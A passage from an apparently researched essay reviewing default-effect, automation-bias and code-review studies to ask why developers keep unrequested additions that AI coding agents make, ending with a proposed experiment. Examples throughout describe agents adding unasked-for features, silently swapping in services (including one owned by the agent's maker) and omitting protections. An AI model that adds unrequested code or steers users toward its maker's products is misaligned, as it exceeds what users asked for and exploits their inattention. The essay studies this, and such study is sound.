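Jachimowicz and colleagues left out every group that had to make an active choice, so their average effect of 0.68 measures the difference between two opposite defaults. It would still be a mistake to use it to predict that a filter half of users want will end up in three quarters of their programs. In the donation experiment, the two defaults produced results 40 percentage points apart, but the donor default differed from active choice by only three points. The meta-analysis doesn't show how much of its average effect lies between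 each default and active choice.

The results also varied widely. Of the 58, 46 showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect and two showed a reversal. In one study that White and colleagues cite, parents decided whether their sons should get a human papillomavirus vaccine. Uptake was 52% when vaccination was the default and 75% when it wasn't.

Default effects were larger for consumer purchases and smaller for environmental decisions. *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, a Behavioral Scientist article by the researchers behind the meta-analysis, suggests that defaults are weaker where people hold strong and divided views. Its example of a choice people care little about is the search engine, and Google pays other browser makers billions of dollars to be the default. The researchers didn't measure how strongly people felt, so this remains a guess, but it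 is easy to test on code. If developers care less about the agent's CSV library than its date filter, the gap between how often they keep an addition and how often they would choose it if asked should be larger for the library. Developers who have had to fix an abandoned library may care more about that choice.

### The dispute over publication bias

Defaults are one kind of "nudge", a change to how a choice is presented that leaves every option open. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect size of 0.45, which they later corrected to 0.43. The average for defaults alone was 0.62.

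Such averages are too high if researchers publish successful experiments and leave failures unpublished. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, applied a statistical correction to the same data, and the overall average fell to 0.04. They didn't estimate defaults separately, but the average for the group that includes defaults, along with changes to the effort options require or the range of options, fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the group's average was 0.23. On the bell-curve reading, an effect of 0.12 would raise 50% to 55% and an effect of 0.23 would raise it to 59%, compared with the 75% implied by the meta-analysis of defaults.

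*No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) also reports corrected averages close to zero, but names defaults as an exception. This is weak support, because the evidence for the exception is the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, which was coauthored by Goldstein, who ran the donation experiment.

A better reason to treat defaults separately is that one correction method, trim and fill, gives opposite results for defaults and for nudges in general. The method uses gaps in the pattern of published results to estimate what missing studies would have found. Jachimowicz and colleagues estimated that the missing default studies would have had larger effects than the published ones, which raised their average to 0.80. Szaszi and colleagues applied the method to all nudges and got 0.08. But such corrections can go wrong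 when studies differ as much as these do, and Jachimowicz and colleagues advise caution about theirs.

Other critics reject the averages altogether. Joe, Leif and Uri (2022), in the Data Colada blog post *Meaningless Means #1*, point out that the data on food nudges include an experiment in which a cafeteria served larger portions of pasta and customers ate more. Barbara Rolls, who ran that experiment, replied that it involved no nudging. Joe, Leif and Uri also suggest that the published average could be too low if researchers don't bother to test defaults whose effect seems obvious.

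Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) challenges the correction for publication bias. The near-zero averages rest on the assumption that true effects are spread symmetrically around their mean, although 91% of the observed effects are positive. The models fit the data only if many studies in which nudges backfired went unpublished. In the post, the average of the positive effects alone is 0.26 in the model Maier and colleagues used and 0.44 in one similar to a model from the other critique.

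The point about symmetry is a good one, but those two averages don't show that a typical nudge works. If effects followed a bell curve centred exactly on zero, with the spread these models estimate, half of all nudges would backfire and the positive half would still average about 0.24 or 0.40. The averages show only that effects vary widely and that some are substantial.

The dispute continued in May 2026, when Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues also corrected for unpublished studies and reached another negative conclusion in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*. For defaults, the individual experiments are more useful than any of the averages. The pension default changed what most new employees did at that company, and correcting for unpublished studies doesn't alter that result. But 0.68 is a poor forecast for an untested setting such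 as code review, where the effect could be much smaller or absent.

### Why people stay with a default

Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Partitioning Default Effects*, give three possible reasons people keep defaults. People may take the default as a recommendation, which later work calls endorsement. They may want to avoid the work of deciding or switching (ease), or they may treat the default as something they already have and so judge the alternative by what they would give up (endowment).

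In one experiment on defaults, participants imagined that a contractor had finished renovating their home, had fitted 18 light bulbs, and was offering to replace them with another kind without charging for labour. As with a coding assistant's additions, somebody had already done the work. The inefficient bulbs cost $9 for the set, and the efficient ones cost $54. When the efficient bulbs were already in place, 20% of participants chose the cheap ones, compared with 44% when the cheap bulbs were in place.

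In this first experiment, participants who said they had followed the contractor's apparent wishes or taken the easier option were no more likely to keep the installed bulbs. The order of participants' thoughts did predict their choice. People tended to think of the advantages of the installed bulbs first, and they thought of more of them.

In a third experiment, Dinner and colleagues controlled the order in which participants listed their reasons. When participants first had to list reasons favouring the installed bulbs, the default effect was 39 percentage points. When others first had to list reasons favouring the alternative, the effect was 7 points and not statistically significant. A default can therefore change which reasons people think of, even when switching is free.

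For the meta-analysis, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters judge how strongly each default was likely to work through endorsement, endowment and ease. Defaults had larger effects where the raters saw more endorsement or endowment, but ease made no difference.

Effort may still matter. The raters had to guess what participants had felt, and the result for endowment fell just short of significance in one check. Effort also varied very little across the experiments. Jachimowicz and colleagues contrast this with Chile, where people who didn't want to be organ donors could once tick a box when renewing an identity card but later needed a notarised statement. In code, the effort of refusing varies at least as much, from one click on Undo to an afternoon of editing and testing.

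### Predictions for the CSV button

If ease affects what users keep, they should keep an addition more often when removing it means editing several files. An experimenter could test this by building the same date filter twice, once in a single file and once spread over six, and giving each version to a random half of the users. Both versions should look identical on the page. This would be a better test than comparing the renamed helper, which appears in six files, with the date filter, which sits in one block, because users may like one of those additions more than the other. The difference in how often users keep the two versions of the filter should be largest among those who don't want it. Spreading the filter over six files also makes the diff longer, so the experimenter would have to check that both groups had noticed the filter.

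If users take additions as recommendations, their opinion of the recommender should affect whether they keep them. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever had set them. If an agent adds a paid service owned by the agent's maker, disclosing the ownership should make users keep the service less often, even though the code and the effort of removing it stay the same. A comment such as "retries follow good practice for network calls" should make users keep the retries more often. Trust in automated advice has its own research literature, and users can also follow a recommendation because it is good.

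In some tools, the agent's edits are already running when the review starts, so the user first sees the date filter in a working page. Other users read "add a date filter" in a plan and decide before any code exists. If endowment matters, more users should keep the filter in the first case, even if deciding takes one click in both. However, those users may also like the filter better because they have seen it work. A version of the third light-bulb experiment would help separate these explanations. Before deciding, half of the users would first write down what is good about a plain export button, and the other half what is good about the filter. If the order of thoughts explains the effect, it should mostly disappear among users who start with the export button.

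Speed may matter too. In four experiments on charitable donations, some of which gave participants only two seconds to decide, White and colleagues found that defaults had more influence on quick decisions and little or none on slower ones. Dinner and colleagues had found no such difference for light bulbs, but their faster group took 23 seconds on average, which White and colleagues consider too slow for a fair test. A developer who presses Keep on a whole diff within seconds should therefore be influenced more by the default than one who reads it for ten minutes. The slower reader will also notice more of the additions, so a test of this prediction should make sure everyone knows what the agent added.

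### Overlooking removal

Users may also keep an addition because they don't think of removing it. In *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (2021), Adams, Converse and colleagues gave participants tasks such as stabilising a Lego structure, where the best solution was to remove a brick. Many added bricks instead. More people found the better solution when the instructions mentioned that removing bricks was free, which suggests that the others had failed to think of removal rather than considered and rejected it.

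Something similar could happen to the date filter after the review. If customers find the export page confusing, its owner may ask the agent for a help text or a clearer label, even though deleting the filter would solve the problem. Users should be less likely to overlook deletion during the review, because an Undo button next to the new lines reminds them that it is possible. One could test this by giving all users the same list with equally easy removal, but starting it with "you can remove any of these" for only some users.

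### Where code differs from pensions and light bulbs

An employee can leave a pension plan without losing anything else, but a coding assistant's additions arrive together with work the user wanted. If a user asks for an export button and the assistant also adds retry logic, keeping the whole diff shows only that the user prefers a button with retries to no button. They might still prefer the button without retries. Users could therefore keep most additions because of this bundling, even without a default effect. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by delivering the plain button first and the retry logic afterwards, as its own change.

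Users can also ask the agent to remove an addition, whereas few people can have someone else fill out their pension form. This weakens the prediction about scattered code, since "remove the date filter" is the same short message whether the filter is in one file or six. Scattering should still make some difference, because the user has to check what the agent removed.

The largest difference is that users may never see the addition. Participants in the donation and light-bulb experiments read a question about the choice they were making, but nobody asks the user about the retry logic. A user who hasn't noticed it keeps it without taking it as a recommendation, growing attached to it or finding it too much trouble to remove. Most participants in the user test by Zhang and colleagues accepted a swapped service without noticing.

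Failing to notice an addition can raise the share of users who keep it as much as a default effect does. Suppose that half of all users would want the date filter if asked. If everyone notices it and the default raises their inclination to keep it by 0.68 standard deviations, 75% keep it. If the default influences no one's judgment but half of users never notice the filter, that half keeps it along with half of the rest, which is also 75%. A clearer list of changes could bring the share down to 50% in the second case but would not change it in the first.

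## What research on automation bias predicts

Most research on defaults doesn't cover users who never notice an addition, but research on automation bias covers a similar failure in pilots and doctors using automated aids. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes a definition of automation bias by Mosier and colleagues, who attribute the resulting errors to people using automated cues instead of checking carefully.

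### Following wrong advice and missing what nobody flagged

The definition covers two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong advice, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because a faulty fire warning light comes on. An omission error is missing a problem that the system did not flag, as when a pilot overlooks a real fire because the light stays off.

Medical researchers use the same distinction for software that advises doctors. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* quotes one such definition, by Goddard and colleagues. Heavy workloads, complex tasks, time pressure and trust in the system all make the bias more likely. In their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey link the bias to complacency, which occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. A developer who answers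 email while an agent edits twelve files has divided their attention in this way.

Both errors could happen with the CSV button. Suppose the agent adds a fallback that writes an empty file whenever the database doesn't respond. A user who keeps it makes a commission error, because somebody will eventually send the accountant an empty list of orders. Suppose the agent also leaves out a check that whoever requests the file is logged in, so anyone with the address can download the customer list. A user who would have thought of that check when writing the code by hand, but doesn't now, makes an omission error.

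Users can also make omission errors about code that is in the diff. If the agent's summary mentions the button but not the fallback, a user who relies on the summary may never look for the fallback.

Researchers need to know how often people make either kind of error without help before they can attribute it to automation. Otherwise, they can't distinguish automation bias from ordinary oversight. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) compared both kinds of error with a control condition without decision support.

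### Checking an AI's figures

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 2,784 online workers on a task that resembles choosing between Keep and Undo. The workers checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a figure for a particular year and category of emissions, and the workers marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the figures, so they knew which were wrong. Everyone saw ten tables, but only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those seven came with a wrong figure.

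Beck and colleagues randomly varied three things. Some participants had to supply the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, while others only had to mark it. Half of the participants could earn a bonus for accuracy. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong.

People who had to supply the right value marked fewer figures as incorrect. They missed more of the AI's errors, but they also rejected fewer figures that were correct. This resolves an apparent contradiction in the paper. Its abstract emphasises that the extra work made people accept more wrong suggestions, yet overall accuracy in the raw results was slightly higher with the extra work, at 68% compared with 66% (p = 0.028). In a regression that also took account of participants' characteristics and the time they spent, accuracy did not differ. The formula shows how more missed errors can go together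 with equal or higher accuracy:

```
accuracy = [4 × (1 − share of errors missed)
          + 3 × (1 − share of correct figures rejected)] / 7
```

If the extra work hypothetically raised the first share by 3 percentage points and lowered the second by 9, accuracy would go up by about 2 points. One table probably helped those who left things alone. Its figure was correct, but recognising this required knowing two ways to account for purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

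This is more direct evidence about effort than the meta-analysis of defaults, because Beck and colleagues assigned the effort at random. They call the tendency weak, though. In code, a user can delete the date filter without replacing it, but a user who rejects the CSV library has to find another or write the code by hand. If the result carries over, users should keep a wrong default choice more often than an equally wrong extra feature. They should also replace fewer libraries that were fine.

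Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else Beck and colleagues examined. About 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI a week earlier. Those sceptical of AI rejected more correct figures, but they caught enough extra errors to be more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may also differ from enthusiasts in other ways. If the same pattern held among developers, enthusiasts would keep more harmful additions and sceptics would delete more useful ones.

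The bonus had no consistent effect. It was worth £0.75, on top of a payment of £1.95, and went only to the most accurate tenth of participants. Perhaps it was too small to matter, or people were already doing their best. Seeing three wrong figures at the start made no meaningful difference either.

The type of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the definitions printed on every screen. The empty-file fallback is probably closer to the last group. A reviewer can see what the code does and still not realise it is a mistake, because whether it is one depends on what the accountant does with the file.

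Some of the missed errors may have nothing to do with automation bias. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so they couldn't tell how many mistakes came from the difficulty of the tables.

### What people stop adding themselves

Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, studied both kinds of error among 18 clinicians, most of them advanced medical students. The clinicians read a set of patient notes, marked every phrase that named a clinical concept, such as a symptom or a drug, and gave it a label from a vocabulary of more than 400,000. In the first stage, they found all the phrases themselves. In the second, most of them received notes in which software had already marked and labelled about three quarters of the relevant phrases. They could accept a suggestion with one click, change its label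 or discard it, much as a developer can with an agent's diff.

Five clinicians also received suggestions for phrases that nobody should have marked, such as "sister" or a fragment running across two sentences. They kept 33% of these on average, and the clinician who kept the fewest kept 16%. The paper gives the number of such phrases as 21 in one place and 32 in another, so the percentage is based on few phrases either way. None of the clinicians in the other groups marked any of the wrong phrases that Levy and colleagues give as examples, so the five kept things that they would probably never have added themselves.

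The omission errors concerned relevant phrases that the software had left unmarked. Clinicians who received suggestions marked a median of 58% of these phrases, compared with 74% for those who didn't. But the 74% comes from only three people, so comparing each person's work in the two stages gives stronger evidence. The share of these phrases that each person marked dropped by an average of 12% among those who received suggestions and rose by 4% among those who didn't.

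The clinicians didn't notice this. All who received suggestions believed the suggestions had made the remaining phrases easier to mark. One said they had double-checked for missing parts, although their share had dropped from 63% to 37%. Clinicians who had been more accurate in the first stage were no less affected. For some clinicians, the software flagged low-confidence labels, but this didn't noticeably change how often they corrected wrong ones.

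Even so, clinicians with suggestions produced slightly more complete annotations overall, because the software had already found most of the phrases. Similarly, an agent's CSV export may be more complete than what the user would have written alone but still lack the login check that the user would have added.

An experiment in the first stage suggests that people check less when software is usually right. After a clinician marked a phrase, the software offered ten possible labels, but for one group Levy and colleagues had removed the right label from some of the lists. This group searched for a better label 73% of the time when the software would normally have offered the right one, and 82% of the time when it usually failed. They found and correctly labelled 53% of the phrases with a removed label, compared with 76% in the other groups. If developers behave similarly, an agent that nearly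 always adds a login check could cause more trouble the one time it leaves it out than an agent that never adds one.

A version of this study for code would have the same developers build some features by hand and others with an agent. If they think of fewer protections when using the agent, including ones the agent leaves out, that would be evidence of omission errors.

### Programmers at work

Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, looked for biases in programmers' ordinary work. They watched seven students and seven professionals for an hour each while the participants worked on projects of their choice and thought aloud, and held interviews afterward. Most participants used ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, so the study covers chat and autocomplete more than agents.

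Zhou and colleagues divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, such as editing a line or pasting in code, and 808 of these involved a language model. They worked with a psychologist to narrow a list of 239 biases to 90 relevant ones and sort these into 15 categories. They then labelled each action with any biases it seemed to show.

By this method, 56.4% of the actions involving a model were biased (456 of 808). The share for the other actions, calculated from the paper's counts, was 43.7%. Actions involving a model made up 46% of all biased actions, although the paper's abstract gives that share as 56.4%.

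Automation bias falls under "suggester preference", a category in which people favour a suggestion because it comes from a more systematic or automated source. This category appeared in 102 of the actions involving a model, or 12.6%, and in ten of the 14 participants. One developer asked ChatGPT for a complete dashboard and pasted in the code without reviewing it. When it failed, he did the same with another assistant until a version ran without errors. Choosing a quick result despite the risk of trouble later was more common, with 156 actions. Impatience may therefore explain more unread code than trust in automation does.

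The percentages measure how often the researchers saw a bias, not how often a bias did damage. Participants later undid or redid 29.8% of the biased actions that involved a model, almost the same as the 29.5% for all actions involving a model. An hour is also too short for many mistakes to surface. And because all the actions come from 14 people, statistical tests that treat each action as independent make the differences look more certain than they are.

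Zhou and colleagues also applied categories from an older study of programmers working without language models. By those categories, 47.1% of all actions were biased, compared with 45.7% in the older study. So language models may change which biases programmers show without making biased actions much more common.

Commission errors are easier to observe this way than omission errors. A researcher can see a developer paste in unread code, but can't see the login check that the developer never thinks of. This may explain why Zhou and colleagues recorded no cases of "resort to default", their category for the default effect, even though most of the 22 developers in a separate survey thought it happened often or always.

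An older experiment, reported by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), compared the security of finished programs. It had five programming tasks in Python, JavaScript and C, according to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024). Participants with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. This false confidence resembles that of the clinicians who thought they had been thorough. Both kinds of error could have contributed to the insecure code, since code can be insecure because it contains a bad line or because it lacks a good one.

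Other early results were less alarming. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which people who wrote C code with an assistant produced only 10% more security bugs than a control group. It also cites a 2023 replication study in which the share of insecure suggestions fell from 36.54% to 27.25%. The replication examined what the assistant suggested, not what people kept, so it provides little evidence about automation bias, though better suggestions leave users with fewer errors to accept.

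These assistants are years out of date, so the figures don't describe current ones. But automation bias may not have faded as the tools have improved, because Beck and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on algorithms that had performed well before. A better assistant makes fewer mistakes, but users may catch a smaller share of them.

### Experts, stakes and distrust

The evidence for automation bias is weaker for people who know the subject and are doing their usual work. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the studies that found it used crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others gave experts a task that wasn't part of their job. Seven studies had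 experts do realistic tasks, and of these, three found much weaker bias and four found none. (The studies with bias add up to ten in this breakdown, so the counts are approximate.)

Developers who work on their own projects should be harder to mislead than the clinicians in the study by Levy and colleagues, because they know the program and may have to repair it later. The clinicians were experts, but annotating notes to train software isn't normally part of their work, and their mistakes had no consequences for them or any patient. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that a lack of incentive explains much of the bias in earlier studies. The bonus in the experiment by Beck and colleagues had no consistent effect, which counts somewhat against this, but a chance of winning 75 pence is a much weaker incentive than having to maintain the code.

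Expertise doesn't always protect people, however. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

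Rating mammograms is part of a radiologist's job, so unfamiliarity with the task doesn't explain the result, although the experiment was a simulation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when they used a language model for diagnosis. Experience with code probably reduces automation bias too, but these results are a reason to doubt that experience eliminates it.

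People can also trust a machine too little. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people turned away from algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms did better than humans overall, a pattern known as algorithm aversion. A developer who has had to repair an agent's bad fallback may start deleting every error check the agent adds, including the ones the program needs.

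Zhou and colleagues saw something like this in their sessions. One participant stopped using the model for debugging after it failed to fix a single bug. Another received a faulty answer and then dismissed the correct one, saying it seemed to be "providing the same thing again". The experiment by Beck and colleagues offers little support for such a strong reaction, since three wrong figures at the start barely affected later judgments. But those figures could only count against the AI if participants recognised them as wrong.

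Automation bias should lead users to keep more unrequested additions, and algorithm aversion should lead them to keep fewer. A moderate average retention rate could therefore come from users who judge each addition on its merits, or from a mix of users who keep nearly everything and users who delete too much.

### Why harmless extras are a poor fit

Beck and colleagues could count mistakes because every figure was either right or wrong. There is no right answer about whether to keep a working date filter, because some users want it and others don't. A user who keeps it without caring either way hasn't made a mistake. Mosier and colleagues define automation bias as resulting in errors, so a high retention rate for harmless extras can't show that automation bias is the cause.

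The theory better fits the user test by Zhang and colleagues, in which most participants overlooked a swapped service. Users may well make omission errors by overlooking the missing limits on password guesses in the applications that Claude Code and Codex built, but nobody tested this.

The inattention behind these errors can also lead users to keep harmless additions without checking them. Someone who approves an agent's permission prompts out of habit may accept the date filter the same way. If the filter is harmless, the user's failure to check it produces no error for researchers to count.

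An experimenter could get around this by adding the harmful empty-file fallback to some diffs and harmless retry logic of the same length to others. If developers kept both about equally often, they either weren't looking or couldn't tell the difference. A large gap would mean that they had judged at least some of the code, which would make inattention a less likely explanation for keeping the retries. The clinicians in the study by Levy and colleagues clearly did some checking, because they accepted over 99% of the fully correct suggestions but only about a third of the wrongly marked phrases.

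Such a test would still not measure the combined effect of many additions that are harmless individually. One unnecessary filter hardly matters, but forty make a program harder to understand and change. Experiments on automation bias score each decision separately, so keeping each of the forty filters would count as correct.

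## Telling a deliberate choice from a failure to notice

How many additions users keep depends on how many they notice and what they do with those. If users only remove additions they have noticed, then

```
P(kept) = P(unnoticed) + P(noticed) × P(kept | noticed)
```

where P(kept | noticed) is the share of noticed additions that users keep. Suppose users notice 60% of additions and remove 30% of those. They keep 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 82% of all additions, but they have seen and kept only 42%.

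Very different behaviour can produce the same 82%, as these invented numbers show:

| Additions noticed | Noticed additions removed | All additions kept | Additions seen and kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18% | 82% | 82% |
| 60% | 30% | 82% | 42% |
| 20% | 90% | 82% | 2% |

Users in the last row reject nearly all the additions they find, but they find so few that their retention rate is similar to that of users who are happy with most additions.

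The identity is slightly too simple, because an unnoticed addition can disappear when the agent rewrites a file or the user rejects a whole diff for another reason. P(kept | noticed) also combines users who want the retry logic with users who would rather not have it but don't bother to remove it. To separate these reasons, researchers would have to measure whether users noticed an addition and whether they would keep it if removing it took no effort.

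### What people remember of their own programs

The swapped-service test by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to measuring the first of these. Other studies have tested more generally what people know about code an agent wrote for them.

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues had 54 computer science students at two US colleges build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half used an agent that edited their files. The other half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, which is well behind current models.

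The students then answered twelve questions about their own program. They could no longer see their code, apart from snippets in the questions, and nobody had told them beforehand that there would be a quiz. These are the average scores:

| Question about the student's own program | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these functions, page elements and style rules does it contain? | 70% | 79% |
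| Which of two equivalent snippets comes from it? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part were different? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50% on the second question, so the agent users could barely recognise their own code. They predicted the program's behaviour about as well as the chatbot users did, but Balepur and colleagues suggest the questions about behaviour may have been too easy.

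Two students said they felt no need to review the agent's changes because they could preview the page. A preview would show them a date filter but probably not retry logic. Another student rarely reviewed anything, despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run".

The students who accepted changes file by file scored 78% on average, compared with 62% for those who let changes through by sending the next prompt. But these groups had only seven and six members, and the students who accepted changes file by file had also done better on a web-development quiz before the task.

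These scores can't be used as an estimate of P(noticed). Typing code makes it easier to recognise later, and a person can read a line, approve of it and forget it. The quiz also covered code the students had needed for the task. In one submission, the agent styled the game board, which the task didn't require. Balepur and colleagues don't report whether the student noticed or wanted the styling.

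A much smaller test supports the same conclusion. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) asked four professional engineers about a script an agent had just written for them. None could say how many functions it had, and only two understood what the first one did. One engineer's reason for leaving the code as it was was that "It worked". With four people and no comparison group, the study can't show how much of this is due to the agent, since many programmers would also miscount the functions in a script they had written themselves.

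In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues used a memory test better suited to studying unrequested additions. Fourteen programmers extended a website for managing conference papers, once with Claude Code and once with Aporia, a tool that asks yes-or-no questions about the design before it writes the code. Afterwards, without access to the code or the application, they described the rules they had implemented, such as who could see a paper's reviews. The researchers compared each rule they described with the code.

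With Claude Code, 12.1% of the rules that participants described contradicted the code, compared with 4.7% with Aporia. Claude Code users also left out an average of 2.57 rules that were in the code, about a fifth of the total. For example, one participant's program listed reviewers alphabetically, but the participant never mentioned any order. The average with Aporia was 1.71, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Participants who left out a rule may have noticed it but thought it too obvious to mention.

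### Planted defects and eye tracking

Researchers can measure noticing more directly by planting something in the code and watching whether people find it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants short Python tasks and an agent whose output the researchers controlled. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't catch. For example, one program that added up a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

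Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 65 cases they did some checking beyond what the task demanded, but in only 35 did a test they ran or requested produce evidence that could have exposed the defect. In five of those 35, they had the evidence but didn't realise what it meant. Noticing an addition can also mean more than one thing, since a user may scroll past the retry logic, read it without understanding it, or understand it without realising that nobody asked for it.

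In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. Asking users whether they are happy with a program is therefore a poor way to find out what they have overlooked.

Using the 39% success rate in the identity as the share of additions users notice would be a mistake, because a date filter is easier to see than a defect, which is meant to look like ordinary code. The study's success rate also ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, which suggests that additions have no single rate either.

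Where a change appears in a review can also affect whether reviewers notice a problem with it. In *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 people reviewed the same set of files in one of two orders. When the file containing a mishandled corner case came first, 34 of 56 reviewers found the defect, but when it came last, only 18 of 50 did. For a second defect, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. Most reviewers said that a file's position had made no difference to them.

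Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) found in *Does Order Matter?* that, in real projects, each additional file in a pull request was associated with 8.7% lower odds that a given file would receive any review comment. They point out that a file may have no comments because it is correct, because someone read it and said nothing, or because everyone overlooked it. Unrequested code that users keep is ambiguous in the same way.

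Eye tracking can only show where people looked, not whether they chose to keep what they saw. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) showed 32 practitioners code written by people, some of it falsely labelled as the work of a language model. Reviewers looked at the labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer for a complex piece, but their eyes moved in jumps as large as those on unlabelled code, which suggests that they didn't read it in more detail.

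The label included a made-up prompt. Seven reviewers said they used it as a list of requirements to check the code against, and their eyes moved back and forth between the prompt and the code. This comparison reveals unrequested additions, but most reviewers didn't report making it. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, gaze did not reliably distinguish tasks in which people fixed the defect from those in which they missed it.

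A third method is to plant suggestions that an attentive user would refuse. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, did this with 55 programming students and an autocomplete tool. When a student needed to count upwards, the tool might offer `count--`, which counts downwards. Students who accepted more suggestions with the Tab key also accepted more of the planted ones (a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect match). Part of this correlation is automatic, because anyone who accepts every suggestion also accepts the planted ones. The method can identify people who accept without looking, but someone who refuses `count--` may still accept a harmless filter without thinking.

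### An experiment to separate the reasons

An experiment could separate these explanations by presenting the same addition to users in different ways. None of the studies above has fully carried out the design proposed below.

Participants ask an agent for the CSV button in a small application. The researchers have written the date filter in advance, so that its code is identical for everyone, and they assign each participant at random to one of three groups:

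- **Built in:** the agent adds the filter without being asked, in the same diff as the button.
- **Offered:** the agent builds the plain button and mentions that it can add a filter. Nothing happens unless the user says yes.
- **Active choice:** the agent asks whether to include a filter and waits for a yes or no before it builds anything.

Final uptake is the share of programs that contain the filter when participants hand them in. The effect of building the filter in is then

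```
effect = uptake(built in) − uptake(active choice)
```

The same subtraction for the offered group shows how many users would choose a filter but don't take up the offer of one. Comparing only the built-in and offered groups would combine the two effects, and in the organ-donation experiment one effect accounted for nearly all of the gap between the two defaults.

After handing in the program, participants list from memory everything it does. They then say whether it has each of several features, some of which it doesn't have. The second step identifies people who noticed a feature but didn't think it worth listing, and the answers about absent features show how often people guess. If 70% of participants say the program has a date filter and 20% of the same group say it has a feature that is absent, a simple correction for guessing puts the share who knew about the filter at (0.70 − 0.20)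 / (1 − 0.20), or about 63%.

Finally, participants see a list of features with a switch next to each one. The researchers have tested the program with and without the filter, so participants who have it can turn it off with one click, and those who don't can turn it on, without breaking anything. The list should include the requested features too, because participants who saw only the extras would have reason to suspect that something was wrong with them.

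A list of the assistant's unrequested additions should be complete. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), developers who started from an automated review found hardly any planted problems that the review hadn't listed. Users given a partial list of additions might likewise stop looking for the rest.

Suppose 82% of the built-in group hand in a program with the filter, compared with 50% of the active-choice group, an effect of 32 percentage points. With the switches, everyone knows about the filter and can remove it without effort, and uptake in the built-in group falls to 60% while the other group stays at 50%. That removes 22 of the 32 points. If 18 of those 22 come from people who hadn't known the filter was there, inattention explains most of the effect, and the effort of removing the filter probably explains the other four. The remaining 10 points could come from people who took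 the filter as a recommendation or had become attached to it.

The researchers must record uptake before they ask any questions, because questions can change what people think of their program. One programmer in the study by Kasibatla and colleagues said that some decisions had only occurred to them while filling out the form. A participant who removes the filter at the end may also have changed their mind, so the four points for effort are only an estimate.

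Researchers should repeat the experiment with retry logic, which users can't see on the page. If users mainly keep things because they don't notice them, the effect should be larger for retries than for the filter, and should shrink more once the switches appear. Both versions are limited by their short sessions, because users don't have to maintain the program afterwards and may like a filter more on the first day than after a year of bug reports.

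Several studies have carried out parts of this design. Kasibatla and colleagues compared Aporia, an agent that puts decisions to the user, with an agent that mostly makes them itself, and checked what users knew afterwards. Participants made about three times as many decisions with Aporia, but different decisions came up in different sessions, so the study can't show whether asking users changed how often they adopted any particular feature. Balepur and colleagues randomly assigned people to an agent or a chatbot and tested their knowledge of the result. Dissanayake and colleagues controlled what the agent delivered, and Krauß and colleagues asked people to judge content they hadn't specifically requested.

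### How many participants it needs

For two groups with expected uptakes p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation for the number of people in each group is

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
```

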